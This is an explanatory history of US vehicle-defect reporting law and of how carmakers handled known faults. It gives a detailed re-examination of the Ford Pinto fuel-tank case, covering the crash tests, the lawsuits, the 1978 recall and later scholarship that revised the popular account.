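# What carmakers knew about deadly defects and what they told regulators

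## Who must report a dangerous fault, and who inside a carmaker learns of it

Several carmakers and parts suppliers have sold vehicles or parts with dangerous faults that some of their staff knew about before regulators or drivers did, in some cases years before. The best-known American cases include the Ford Pinto's fuel tank in the 1970s, General Motors' ignition switch and Takata's airbag inflators. The cases differ a good deal in what staff knew and did about the fault, but the legal setting is much the same in all of them, because US law leaves it mostly to the maker to find and report a dangerous fault.

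Before 1966, no federal law required a carmaker to tell anyone about a dangerous fault. According to Jalopnik's *General Motors Has Had Major Problems With Recalls*, General Motors (GM) had its dealers repair the power brakes of the 1953 Buick at GM's expense whenever one of the cars came into the shop, even if the owner had no complaint. One dealer said in court that GM had told it not to notify customers. The story came out because a man named Comstock lost a leg in January 1954 and the case went to court.

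### The Corvair and the 1966 Act

In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about carmakers' resistance to safety features. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined GM car. On the 1960 to 1963 models a rear wheel could tuck under the car in a hard turn, and safe handling depended on keeping the front tyres at a much lower pressure than the rear, which few owners knew. Nader was also an unpaid adviser on car safety to a Senate subcommittee. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), the book drew little attention until the subcommittee heard that GM had hired detectives to follow him. GM's president, James Roche, apologised to the senators in March 1966. He said the company had hired the detective without his knowledge, according to Time's *Investigations*. The book became a best-seller, and the National Traffic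 and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law that September.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has enforced the Act since 1970, tested a 1963 Corvair against four other cars of its day and concluded in 1972 that it handled at least as well as some of them. But the case for the Act never rested on the Corvair's suspension alone, and the Buick brakes are a better argument for it.

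Under the Act, the government writes minimum safety standards, but no official approves a car before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that its own vehicles comply. The law firm Dykema's *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016) calls this a "self-certification regulatory structure". NHTSA tests only a small share of what makers sell. The standards cover only the hazards that somebody has thought to regulate, so a car can meet every standard and still be dangerous. For that reason, the Act also requires makers to report and repair defects, whether or not a standard covers them. Under the U.S. Code, meeting a standard does not protect a maker from an injured driver's lawsuit.

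NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation is small for the industry it oversees. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) puts the office's staff at a little over 90. In 2019 they received 75,267 complaints from the public and more than 125,000 field reports and service bulletins from carmakers, and they opened 37 new investigations. They rank possible defects on a grid by the severity and frequency of the harm. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), the Department of Transportation's internal auditor, found that the office had still not fully established or applied these procedures. Even if it had, it would still depend on what carmakers chose to send.

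### When the five days begin

The legal definition of a safety defect has two parts. There must be a defect, which the statute defines loosely as any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. The defect must also create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident.

Judges have read both parts broadly. NHTSA (2016) collected their rulings in a guidance notice. A "significant number" of failures, meaning more than a trivial number, is enough to show a defect. If a part's failure record is bad enough, the engineering cause doesn't have to be identified. If the cause is known, a defect can be shown before anything fails, and the notice applies this to software as well. Nobody has to have been hurt, either. In a case about carburettors that could start engine fires, the court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of future injuries was too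 many. Loss of control counts as a safety matter more or less automatically.

The duty to report has a narrow trigger. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a carmaker must notify the government and owners if it "learns" of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. Under the five-day rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the report is due within five working days after a defect "has been determined to be safety related". Suppliers must report too. If a faulty part went into several makers' vehicles, the supplier must report on the part and each carmaker on its own cars.

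In 1971 the truck maker International Harvester asked for fifteen days instead of five to report a defect, according to the NHTSA letter by Carter (1971) in *FMVSR Interpretation*. The extra ten days hardly matter, because the long delays happen before the reporting period begins, while a company is still studying the problem.

A company has good reasons to keep studying a suspected defect. Once it determines that a safety defect exists, it must offer free repairs, write to every owner and make a public filing that plaintiffs' lawyers will read. The filing must include a chronology of the events that led to the decision, with the dates on which warranty claims and field reports came in, so it will show if the company decided late. Another round of tests costs little by comparison, and no engineer looks irresponsible for asking for more data. A decision can be delayed without anyone intending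 to hide anything, simply because no one wants to be the first to say "safety defect".

GM once argued in court that a carmaker's duty to notify arises only after it has in fact determined that a safety defect exists, and that nothing obliges it to make that determination. The government had sued over GM's 1980 "X-cars", a family of 1.1 million compact cars, alleging that their rear wheels locked too early in braking. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to let a maker escape the duty by "declining, however innocently, to reach its own conclusion". Four years later, the same court said the duty arises when a maker determined, or should have determined, that it had a safety defect. NHTSA now describes the deadline as five working days from when the maker "knew or should have known" of the defect.

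That closed the loophole on paper, but to use the rule the government must prove that the defect was real, and with the X-cars it could not. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) that the trial took 113 court days and filled more than 16,000 pages of transcript. NHTSA's own tests on dry asphalt found that 35% of the X-cars locked their rear wheels first, against 92% of comparable cars. An agency official conceded that NHTSA had no engineering explanation for the high complaint rate. GM won on every count decided. A maker's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a "should have known" case is slow, expensive and far from certain to succeed.

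### The path of a warning

The X-car trial also produced an unusually full account of how a warning moves up through a carmaker, though the court ultimately found no defect.

In the autumn of 1978, before the X-car went on sale, GM had drivers from the general public test early cars on a harsh durability course. Some reported that the rear wheels locked. The test staff wrote up each incident and sent the reports to brake engineers at Buick, the division in charge of the braking system. The engineers rode in the cars, found glazed or cracked linings only on the wheel that had locked, and attributed the locking to a single overheated brake. They did not regard it as a safety problem, since a car with one locked rear wheel remains controllable.

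The test staff raised the matter with senior management anyway, at a product review in Arizona in mid-December. GM's president said he did not want to start production with a fault that might later require refitting finished cars. Management set up a task force of about 20 engineers and support staff, which recommended on 23 January 1979 that production go ahead on schedule. Its reasoning was accepted at three more meetings, the last attended by senior corporate managers, and the car went on sale in April.

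The warning reached senior managers within months, along with an explanation that determined how they responded. Details could also change as information moved up the company. Buick presented three changes to the rear brakes as the task force's recommendations, but NHTSA later looked for another task force document to confirm this and found none. GM adopted the changes, but it had built nearly 294,000 cars with the old rear-brake valve before the new one reached the assembly line.

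After a car goes on sale, warnings reach the maker by more routes and go to different offices. A dealer who replaces a part under warranty sends in a claim, which may record the part and the cost but not what happened to the driver. Dealers and the maker's own representatives write field reports on failures they have seen, and owners complain. Injured people and their families make claims or sue, and those files go to the lawyers. The warranty figures can therefore show a cracked part as a modest expense while the legal department has a file on a death involving the same part, and nobody has both records. Under a law passed in 2000, makers must also send NHTSA regular counts of much of this information, which is known as early warning reporting.

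Product investigators, engineers who look into faults in cars already on the road, piece together the separate reports of a fault. The law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA* advises makers to screen warranty claims, complaints and field reports for signs that a fault needs investigating. Companies arrange the later stages differently, but in a large one the investigators typically report to a committee of managers from engineering, quality, legal and other departments. This committee, or executives above it, decides whether to recall. The investigator who understands the fault best usually has no vote. The statute puts the duty to report on "a manufacturer" and does not specify whose knowledge or decision inside the company counts.

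NHTSA can order a recall, but it must first give the maker a chance to argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. The Department of Justice can also ask a federal court to order a recall, and the 1983 ruling established that it need not wait for NHTSA to finish. Neither happens often. Schwartz and Adler (1984), in *Product Recalls*, observed that makers undertake most recalls voluntarily. This still holds. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls, covering 38.6 million vehicles, and had only 88 formal investigations. Many of the "voluntary" recalls follow a conversation with the agency. When a maker agrees to a recall during or after a formal investigation, NHTSA counts it as an "influenced recall".

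### Four kinds of failure

Take an invented van. Its brake hose rubs against a bracket, and after about 40,000 miles the hose can wear through.

Suppose first that warranty staff notice a run of leaking hoses. They assume that the van's second brake circuit will always stop the van, so they file the leaks as a nuisance and a cost. This is an unrecognised hazard, meaning that staff know of the fault but do not see that it endangers people.

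Now suppose that a test engineer drives the fully loaded van down a steep hill with only one brake circuit working and finds that it will not stop in time. She writes a memo to her manager, who thinks the test is unrealistic and files the memo, so the recall committee never hears of the problem. This is knowledge not passed up, because the engineer understands the danger but the people with the power to act do not.

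If the memo does reach the committee in March, the members may accept it but ask for one more study, then wait for a cheaper replacement hose, and not notify NHTSA until November. This would be delayed disclosure, because people who could have acted knew of the danger and put off telling the regulator.

Falsification requires someone to change the record, for example by reporting to NHTSA that a hose failed at 90,000 miles when the laboratory's wear test showed it failing at 38,000.

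The hose is equally dangerous in all four versions, but the remedies have little in common. Better training might help the warranty staff, and a direct line to the committee would help the engineer, but neither would help when the committee already knows. The evidence needed also differs. To show delay, an investigator must establish who read the memo and when, while two copies of one test report with different numbers can be enough to show falsification. The "should have determined" test can apply even to the first two versions, because a maker may break the five-day rule without any executive knowing of the danger. Real companies also move from one version to another over the years, and much of the argument over the famous cases is about when they did.

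### How outsiders find out

The public record seldom settles such arguments. NHTSA publishes owners' complaints, recall filings and makers' bulletins to dealers, but it removes confidential business information from its investigation files, and the warranty figures it receives are totals without details of individual claims. The carmaker itself writes the chronology in a recall filing, from which outsiders can learn when the claims came in. To find out who argued for a recall, who said no and in which meeting, they have mostly had to rely on lawsuits, leaks, prosecutions and inquiries that the companies themselves commissioned.

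Lawsuits have the longest history. An injured person's lawyers can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath. But they look for what helps their client, and only where somebody has been hurt and has sued. Many cases end in a settlement that keeps the documents confidential. Documents can also mislead readers who don't know the thinking behind them. In the X-car case, GM insisted that its engineers had read all the early reports from one test route as trouble with a single wheel, though the reports did not say so. The judge thought the internal documents might have been convincing corroboration if the government had first proved a defect. Without that proof, he wrote, they showed only engineers arguing, "sometimes heatedly", about imperfect brakes.

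A leak can reveal the facts much sooner, while the cars are still on the road. Federal law forbids carmakers, suppliers and dealers from punishing an employee who reports a defect to NHTSA, and more recent law also offers rewards. But a leaker passes on only what he or she has, which may be one alarming memo without the reply that addressed it.

Prosecutors can compel testimony and seize records, so they often find out more than anyone else. Much of what they find never becomes public, because many corporate cases end without a trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company admits certain facts, pays and complies with the terms. The two sides negotiate the account the company admits to, called the statement of facts. It is reliable on what the company concedes, but it is written to support the charge and commonly does not name employees.

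A company in trouble may also hire a law firm to investigate it. The firm's lawyers can read far more internal files than any plaintiff could afford to, and can interview staff ranging from test-track workers to board members. But they cannot force former employees or suppliers to talk, and their client may still be facing lawsuits and prosecutors when the report comes out.

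## The Ford Pinto, 1968 to 1981, and how later research revised the story

When people say that a carmaker knew its car was dangerous and sold it anyway, most have the Ford Pinto in mind. Ford sold this small, cheap car from September 1970 to 1980, and in some rear-end crashes its fuel tank leaked and the fuel caught fire. In the familiar version, Ford calculated that paying the victims would be cheaper than fixing the tank. Since the early 1990s, a law professor, two sociologists and a former Ford recall official have re-examined the evidence and found much of that version to be wrong, but Ford's own crash tests remain as damaging as ever as evidence against Ford.

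### The tank and the crash tests

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president, wanted a small car to compete with Volkswagen and the Japanese makers, and he limited it to 2,000 pounds and $2,000. Ford took about 25 months from conception to production, compared with an industry norm of 43. To save time, the company started on the tooling, the machines that stamp and press the parts, while engineers were still developing the car. After that, any change to the shape of the body was expensive.

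The California appeal judge Tamura (1981) gives the fullest official account of the Pinto's design in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* The stylists worked ahead of the engineers, and the shape they chose required a fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of "crush space", the room in which a car's rear can crumple. No other American car had so little. European and Japanese makers of small cars preferred to put the tank above the axle. The Pinto also lacked "hat sections", lengthwise steel members that stiffen the rear of a car. The differential housing, the bulge in the middle of the axle that holds the gears, sat just ahead of the tank and had an exposed flange and a row of bolt heads. A hard enough blow from behind would push the tank onto them.

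Tamura also described the bumper as little more than a chrome strip, weaker than on any other American car. This was probably unfair to Ford. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley 2005) cites the later testimony of Byron Bloch, an expert witness against Ford. He conceded under cross-examination that the bumpers on three rival small cars were about the same, adding, "I would say they were all bad."

Ford crash-tested prototypes and two production Pintos, partly to see whether the car would meet a rear-impact rule that NHTSA was drafting. In January 1969 the agency proposed a test in which a moving barrier, a kind of heavy trolley, hits the back of a stationary car at 20 miles per hour. Ford publicly supported that test. In August 1970, the month the Pinto went into production, NHTSA proposed a fixed barrier instead. This test is harder at the same speed because a car that hits a wall cannot roll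 away from the blow, so its body has to absorb nearly all of it. The agency wanted cars to pass at 20 mph from 1972 and at 30 mph from 1973.

The Pinto failed even the milder test. When a moving barrier struck prototypes at 21 mph, it drove their fuel tanks forward and punctured them, and more fuel leaked than the proposed rule allowed. When a production Pinto hit a fixed barrier at 21 mph, the impact tore the filler neck out of the tank, and a bolt head on the differential housing punctured the tank. In at least one test, fuel entered the driver's compartment through seams that had split between the rear wheel wells and the floor.

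Ford's engineers also tested remedies, which worked. With a rubber bladder inside the tank, a car could hit a fixed barrier at 21 mph without leaking, even though the tank was punctured. Vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31 mph. A Pinto with two hat sections passed at 20 mph with no leak.

According to the court's opinion, cross members for the rear structure would have cost $1.80 a car, lengthwise members $2.40, an axle with a smooth housing $2.10, a better bumper $2.60 and eight more inches of crush space $6.40. All five would have cost $15.30, less than 1% of the car's target cost, and would have let the tank survive a blow from a full-sized Ford at 34 to 38 mph. A simple shield between the tank and the differential would have cost $2.35. These per-car figures leave out how a late change would have affected the schedule and the tooling already under way, an omission that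 matters for the extra crush space but hardly at all for a shield.

### Who approved the car

The engineers responsible for each component approved it and sent it to their supervisors for approval, and so on up to two engineering vice presidents, Robert Alexander and Harold MacDonald, and finally Iacocca. According to Tamura, the crash-test results went up the same chain, and the officials who approved production knew about them.

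The main witness for this was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme. He testified that Ford's highest management knew the tank could rupture at low speeds and knew of cheap fixes, but went ahead to save money. He also recalled conversations from late 1968 or early 1969 onward in which two senior engineers worried about the fuel system and complained that management would not change the design if it cost anything. Copp's successor, an engineer named Kennedy, admitted that test results had gone to his own superiors. The chassis and vehicle engineers had requested two of the tests to show that moving the tank was advisable.

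In a September 1970 report, Ford's chassis designers wrote that the proposed fixed-barrier tests would probably mean moving fuel tanks to a protected place such as above the axle. They noted that there were no plans to do so, and that the Pinto would be the hardest Ford line to bring into compliance. In April 1971 MacDonald chaired a product review meeting where participants discussed how much Ford could save by deferring even minimal fixes. The report and the record of the meeting both date from after production began, so they are good evidence of what Ford knew while it was selling Pintos but weaker evidence of what its executives knew when they approved the car. The case about the approval itself depends on the early tests, Kennedy's admission and Copp.

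An appeal court does not retry the facts. Ford was challenging a verdict against it, so the judges had to resolve every conflict in the evidence in favour of the plaintiffs and draw every reasonable inference for them. Tamura's account therefore describes what a jury was entitled to believe. When he writes that it is "reasonable to infer" that policy-makers at Ford knew of the September report, he is applying that rule, and a neutral historian might want more evidence.

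Ford had ended Copp's employment, and it objected when he told the jury why. The plaintiffs' lawyers did not reveal his name until well into the trial, and the judge refused Ford's requests to question him beforehand. Copp later told Gary Schwartz, the law professor whose *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) began the revision, that he had also been a major source for the magazine article that made the Pinto notorious. The article and the trial both relied on Copp on this point, so they do not independently confirm each other.

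Another of the article's sources contradicted Copp. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* quotes an unnamed engineer, described as a long-serving high official. When the reporter asked him whether anyone had told Iacocca that the tank was unsafe, he replied "Hell no" and said that anyone who did would have lost his job. In his account the warning never reached Iacocca, while in Copp's it reached the top and management overruled it. Ford's critics have generally used both accounts without noticing that they conflict.

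### The crash on Interstate 15

On 28 May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto through San Bernardino, California, with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw as her passenger. A faulty carburettor float sank and flooded the engine, and the car stalled in the middle lane of the freeway. The driver of a Ford Galaxie braked but hit the Pinto at between 28 and 37 mph, and the Pinto's interior filled with flames. The plaintiffs' expert gave an account very close to what Ford had seen in its tests: the differential's flange or one of its bolts had punctured the tank, and fuel had sprayed into the car through gaps between the wheel wells and the floor.

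Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns to his face and whole body, and he lost parts of several fingers and of his left ear. He and Gray's family sued. In February 1978, after a six-month trial, the jury awarded them a combined total of about $3.1 million in compensation and gave Grimshaw another $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*, the jurors wanted the sum to exceed Ford's profit on the Pinto, which was $124 million. The Center is a consumer group that had campaigned against the car, so it is a partisan source.

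The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. Ford appealed, and in 1981 the Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award. The $15.30 package would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 mph, so a jury that believed the plaintiffs' figures could conclude that the package would probably have saved Gray.

### The article and the recall

The Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto in April 1974, after lawyers told it of three deaths and four serious injuries. NHTSA decided there was not enough evidence to open a defect investigation. In August 1977, Mother Jones published the article by its reporter Mark Dowie, who had drawn on the Center's files. The magazine included a coupon that readers could cut out and mail to NHTSA.

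Mother Jones made four lasting charges against Ford. It said the company had found in pre-production tests that the tank ruptured easily, had gone ahead because the tooling was under way, and had lobbied for eight years against a federal standard that would have forced a redesign. It also said Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury, and perhaps as many as 900. Dowie also wrote that Ford officials had denied under oath ever crash-testing the Pinto. That would be much graver than selling a weak tank, but he named no official and gave no date.

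Ford did lobby over Standard 301, the federal rule on fuel leaks in crashes. The rule at first covered only frontal impacts, and its rear-impact test did not apply until the 1977 models. According to Dowie, Ford first argued that car fires were rare, then that rear-end collisions were rare, and then that the impact would have killed most of the victims anyway. NHTSA studied each argument in turn, and one of its studies found that rear-end collisions were seven and a half times as likely as frontal ones to spill fuel. Dowie's article leaves out that the proposed test kept changing. Ford had backed the moving-barrier version, and in the early 1970s it decided to meet that version voluntarily across its cars by 1973, the year the Pinto got its hat sections.

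Within days of the article, NHTSA opened an investigation. It hired contractors to crash Pintos, and a 1976 model lost all its fuel in less than a minute after an impact at just over 30 mph. In some tests, the agency's engineers created something close to a worst case. They used a large, heavy car instead of the standard barrier, weighted its nose so that it would slide under the Pinto's rear, filled the Pinto's tank with petrol instead of a non-flammable fluid, and switched on the striking car's headlights to supply a spark. Sociologists later asked an NHTSA engineer why the agency had forced a recall over a 35 mph test that most small cars of the time would have failed. He answered that your friends getting away with shoplifting doesn't mean that you should too.

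On 8 May 1978 NHTSA told Ford that it had made an initial finding of a safety defect. On 9 June, days before a public hearing, Ford announced a recall of about 1.5 million cars, the largest by any carmaker until then. In its formal letter to the agency on 15 June, Ford wrote that it was recalling the cars "despite our disagreement" with the finding. For the required chronology, it wrote only that the events behind the finding were "presumably contained in the NHTSA file". Ditlow (2011) filed a copy of the letter with NHTSA in *PE10-031 Docket Submission*, when he ran the Center for Auto Safety and wanted a precedent for recalling a car that had met the fuel-system standard of its day.

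So Ford never told the regulator that it had found a defect. It agreed to a recall to end a public controversy, and it did not tell the regulator what it had known or when.

The repair, which took less than an hour, added a longer filler pipe with a better seal and a plastic shield on the front of the tank. Dowie had described a pre-production test in which a one-dollar, one-pound plastic baffle in the same place kept the tank intact. Ford had by then fitted such a baffle to the 1977 Pinto, which passed NHTSA's new rear-impact test although the agency had expected it to fail. The agency's engineer saw no other noticeable change from the 1976 model. Ford wrote to owners that the repair would not bring the older cars up to the 1977 standard but would significantly reduce the risk. That letter makes it hard to believe that the remedy was out of reach in 1970.

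### *Indiana v. Ford*

Dealers did not have the parts until September 1978, and the Center for Auto Safety counted six people who died in Pinto fires in the meantime. Three of them were Judy Ann Ulrich, 18, her sister Lynn Marie, 16, and their cousin Donna, 18. On 10 August a Chevrolet van hit their 1973 Pinto from behind on a highway near Elkhart, Indiana. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, the first homicide charge against an American corporation over a defective product.

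Ford spent about $1 million on its defence and had a staff of 80. The local prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, had about $20,000 and some law school volunteers. Ford faced a fine of at most $30,000, but a conviction would have invited more prosecutions. Epstein's *Is Pinto a Criminal?* (1980) describes two setbacks for the prosecution. First, the judge excluded Ford's tests of pre-1973 Pintos on the ground that the design had changed, so the jury did not see the evidence that had mattered most in California. Second, the prosecution needed to show that the impact speed was low, because no small car of the time could have protected its fuel in a very fast collision. Cosentino claimed a difference of only 15 mph between the two vehicles, but a hospital orderly testified that Judy Ann had told him before she died that they had stopped on the road to pick up a fuel cap. If the Pinto was standing still,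 the van had hit it at well over 15 mph.

Ford's lawyers also showed films of test crashes in which Chevrolet vans did similar damage to several other cars, including a Vega, a Gremlin and a Toyota Corolla. On 13 March 1980 the jury acquitted the company.

The acquittal is very little help in judging Ford's conduct in 1970, because by the end of the trial the jury was deciding whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or offer repairs before the crash, which happened two months into the recall. The Center for Auto Safety blamed the acquittal on the speeding van, the prosecutor's small budget and the exclusion of NHTSA's tests from evidence.

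Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought that Cosentino should never have brought the case. He argued that civil courts tell manufacturers to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, so a criminal court cannot treat that weighing as proof of recklessness. He would have required proof that Ford's officials actually believed the design to be unreasonably dangerous. This is a sensible standard for a crime. It also separates knowing that a tank leaked at 21 mph from believing that the car was therefore unfit to sell, which people confuse when they say "Ford knew".

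### What the memo was for

The best-known piece of evidence against Ford is a seven-page memo from 1973 by two of its employees, Grush and Saunby, called "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires". Mother Jones (1977) printed the table at its centre, which sets the benefits of a safety change against its cost:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
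| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars modified | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks modified | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **Cost** | | | **about $137 million** |

The cost is almost three times the benefit, so on these figures the change was not worth making. Dowie presented the table as the reason Ford had left the Pinto's tank alone for years. The Center for Auto Safety went further and described a study showing that it would be cheaper for Ford to pay for burn deaths than to modify the tank.

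The table alone refutes both readings. Ford built about 3.2 million Pintos in ten years, so the table's 12.5 million vehicles cannot all be Pintos. They are the cars and light trucks that all makers sold in the United States in a year. The table has no line for lawsuits or settlements because Grush and Saunby were estimating the cost of fires to society, using values that NHTSA had published, such as its 1972 figure of $200,725 for a death. The heading refers to a "static rollover test", in which a tester turns a crashed car over and measures the leak, and the table does not cover rear-end collisions. Dowie's own article makes clear that Ford sent the memo to the regulator to argue against a proposed rule. By 1973, when the memo was written, the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years, so nobody could have used the memo to choose its tank.

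Almost everyone, including people who defended Ford, accepted the mistaken claim that the company had refused a $10 part that would have prevented 180 deaths. Epstein defended Ford by arguing that the refusal was correct.

A better criticism of the memo's analysis, which Dowie also made, is that Grush and Saunby assumed one serious burn injury for every death. Andrew McGuire, of a burn centre in northern California, put the ratio of burn injuries to deaths at ten to one. That ratio would raise the number of injuries in the table to 1,800 and the benefit to about $158 million, which is more than the cost. McGuire's ratio may include burns far less serious than those Ford was pricing, so this doesn't prove that the rule was worth having. But the memo's conclusion depended on the injury count, which Ford had reason to keep low. Dowie also objected that a rubber bladder cost $5.08, not $11. That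 correction alone would not have changed the result, because 12.5 million bladders would still cost more than $63 million, which exceeds the benefit Ford calculated.

The report from the April 1971 meeting is the best evidence that Ford weighed money against the safety of its fuel tanks. It was an internal document about the fuel systems of Ford's own cars, and it set out what the company would save by waiting. It is much less dramatic than a price on a human life, and looks like ordinary cost control of the kind that also figured in GM's decisions about its ignition switch.

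### How many people died

NHTSA's investigators looked for Pinto fires in every source they could find, including Ford's records. According to Schwartz, they knew of 38 rear-end impacts up to the middle of 1977 that had caused a leak or a fire, with 27 deaths and 24 non-fatal burn injuries. NHTSA's national file of fatal accidents, which began in 1975, listed 17 deaths over two and a half years in rear-end Pinto crashes with fire.

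Neither figure is exact. The national file does not distinguish deaths caused by fire from deaths caused by impact, so 17 may be too high, and 27 may be too low because there was no such file before 1975. But the claim of 500 deaths cannot be right. The file records about seven deaths a year from 1975 to 1977, when some two million Pintos were on the road. For the total to reach 500, more than 450 people would have to have died in the earlier years, when there were far fewer Pintos. Dowie also predicted 70 or more deaths a year in the older Pintos, ten times the rate in the national file.

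Schwartz then asked how the Pinto compared with other cars, and the answer depends heavily on which deaths are counted. In 1975 and 1976 Pintos were 1.9% of all cars and were in 1.9% of fatal accidents with some fire. According to Schwartz's figures, as Danley reproduces them, there were 7.0 such accidents a year for every million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general and 6.8 for all cars. The Pinto did better on deaths of every kind, with a rate almost 9% below the average for the smallest cars in 1975 and almost 5% below it in 1976. The Volkswagen Beetle and one of the Datsuns did so much worse that Danley wonders why nobody wrote a similar exposé about Volkswagen.

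These are good reasons to stop calling the Pinto the most dangerous car of its day, but they are poor evidence about the tank. Only about 4% of fatal accidents at the time involved fire, and only about 15% of those fires followed a rear-end collision, so rear-end fires accounted for about 0.6% of fatal accidents. A car could have twice the normal risk of a fatal rear-end fire with almost no change in its overall death rate. The relevant figure for the charge against Ford is the rate of fatal rear-end fires, which was higher for the Pinto than for its rivals. Ford's own analysis, covering 1975 to 1980, put the rate at 2.74 for the Pinto and 2.24 for other small cars, making the Pinto's about a fifth higher.

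Schwartz was wary of this comparison. The other small cars included the Beetle, which has its engine at the back and its tank elsewhere, so the group looked safer than cars laid out like the Pinto. But the Pintos included improved models from 1977 onward, and the recall had reached some of the older ones by 1980, so the original design's figure was probably worse than 2.74. There were also too few deaths for a precise comparison. Schwartz concluded that the word "firetrap" was unjustified, that the jury was right to hold Ford liable to Grimshaw, and that the punitive damages were hard to defend.

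NHTSA's later studies of Standard 301 suggest that tens of lives a year were at stake across the country. An early evaluation found that the standard had reduced fires in car crashes but could find no effect on deaths. The agency has since made the rear-impact test much harder, raising the speed to 50 mph. It found 50 to 60% fewer fires after rear impacts with the upgrade, and estimated that the change would save 23 lives a year once every vehicle complied.

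### Whether anyone decided

Statistics cannot establish what people inside Ford were thinking. In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) examined original documents, interviewed people who had been involved, and argued that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle. They found separate departments doing routine work in an industry where firms, regulators and courts shared much the same idea of an acceptable small car, rather than the usual story's group of executives who looked at the danger and chose profit.

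The details make this plausible. American carmakers put fuel tanks behind the axle, and at the Indiana trial Ford's lawyers pointed out that all 55 million of GM's cars had theirs there. Ford's engineers ran the early tests largely to work out how to test for a new rule, and did not use them to judge one particular car. They were unhappy with the results but thought them inconclusive, and engineers are cautious about unproven devices such as bladders. A tank above the axle would not fit in the hatchback or the estate version. MacDonald also believed that it brought fuel closer to the passengers and would be more dangerous in a side collision. He told the Indiana jury that his own father had died in a car crash.

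However, some people at Ford plainly did see a danger. Copp's two colleagues were worried before the car existed. Dowie writes that by 1971 an engineer named Lou Tubben was concerned enough about fuel tanks to prepare a presentation on safer designs. His boss invited all the company's engineers and the main production planners, but only the two of them came. That story comes from an anonymous source, but it would fit Lee and Ermann's account quite well, since nobody had to suppress the warning when no department was responsible for listening to it.

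The strong form of their thesis is difficult to reconcile with the fact that executives approved the car and had been sent test results. But perhaps nobody ever asked them directly whether the car was too dangerous to sell.

The recall office did have to face that question. *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) is an account by Dennis Gioia, who became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973 and a professor of management after leaving the company. He recalled that his office handled many possible recalls at once and looked for signs that had been useful before, chiefly a frequent failure or a cause that engineers could trace to a particular part. The first field reports, of a few Pintos burning after low-speed collisions, showed neither. The group voted against a recall, and Gioia voted with it. Both did so again later, when evidence from the crash tests was available.

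He explained this with the idea of a "script", a mental routine for dealing quickly with a familiar kind of case. The Pinto files did not match the script for a recall, so he did not see them as an ethical problem, although he had arrived at Ford with strong views about corporate responsibility. The account is a memoir written almost twenty years afterwards, and he had every reason to want an explanation other than callousness. Still, he was admitting to two votes that few people would have known about, and NHTSA had also seen no case when it looked at similar reports in 1974.

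Gioia's votes are close to a case of an unrecognised hazard, but he had seen reports of burned cars. His office knew that Pintos were catching fire but did not think there were enough fires to matter. A procedure that depends so much on frequency will tend to miss a rare failure with terrible results.

### What survives of the charge

By the start of production, Ford knew from its own tests that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear impact at about 21 mph. Kennedy, who had no known quarrel with the company, confirmed that test results went to his superiors. Ford also knew by then or soon afterwards that simple changes would help. It sold the car for several years without most of them, and in April 1971 senior managers discussed the money they could save by waiting.

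The defence that every small car was the same is only partly true. In the Indiana films, other cars fared as badly as the Pinto in high-speed collisions with a van. But Danley acknowledges that at lower speeds the Chevrolet Vega, which GM introduced in the same week as the Pinto, passed rear-impact fuel tests that the Pinto failed.

There is no good evidence that Ford chose the tank by comparing the price of lawsuits with the price of a repair, or that Pinto fires killed hundreds of people. Iacocca and the vice presidents also probably did not believe they were selling a car much more dangerous than other small cars. Copp swore that they understood the risk of death, and a jury believed him. Lee and Ermann, who had more documents and were not working for a client, found no point at which the executives knowingly chose to accept that risk.

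Danley asks how much moral blame anyone can infer from a legal verdict. The question matters for the Pinto because the legal standards differed. The Gray family won under strict liability, which requires proof of a defective product but not of bad conduct. Grimshaw's punitive damages required proof of malice. The Indiana prosecutors had to prove recklessness, while NHTSA had to find only an unreasonable risk. The tank could therefore be a safety defect, and Ford could owe the Grays money, without any of its managers being guilty of homicide.

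Two weeks before the jury began deliberating, California's highest court issued a ruling that encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Schwartz thought that many firms had nonetheless become afraid to do this explicitly, because jurors find such calculations unforgivable. If an engineer writes down that a fix would cost $2.35 and might save a life, a plaintiff can use the document as powerful evidence. The jury's reaction would lead some companies to fix more tanks and others to put less in writing.

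## Ford ignition modules, Mitsubishi and Firestone: hidden complaints and the reporting law of 2000

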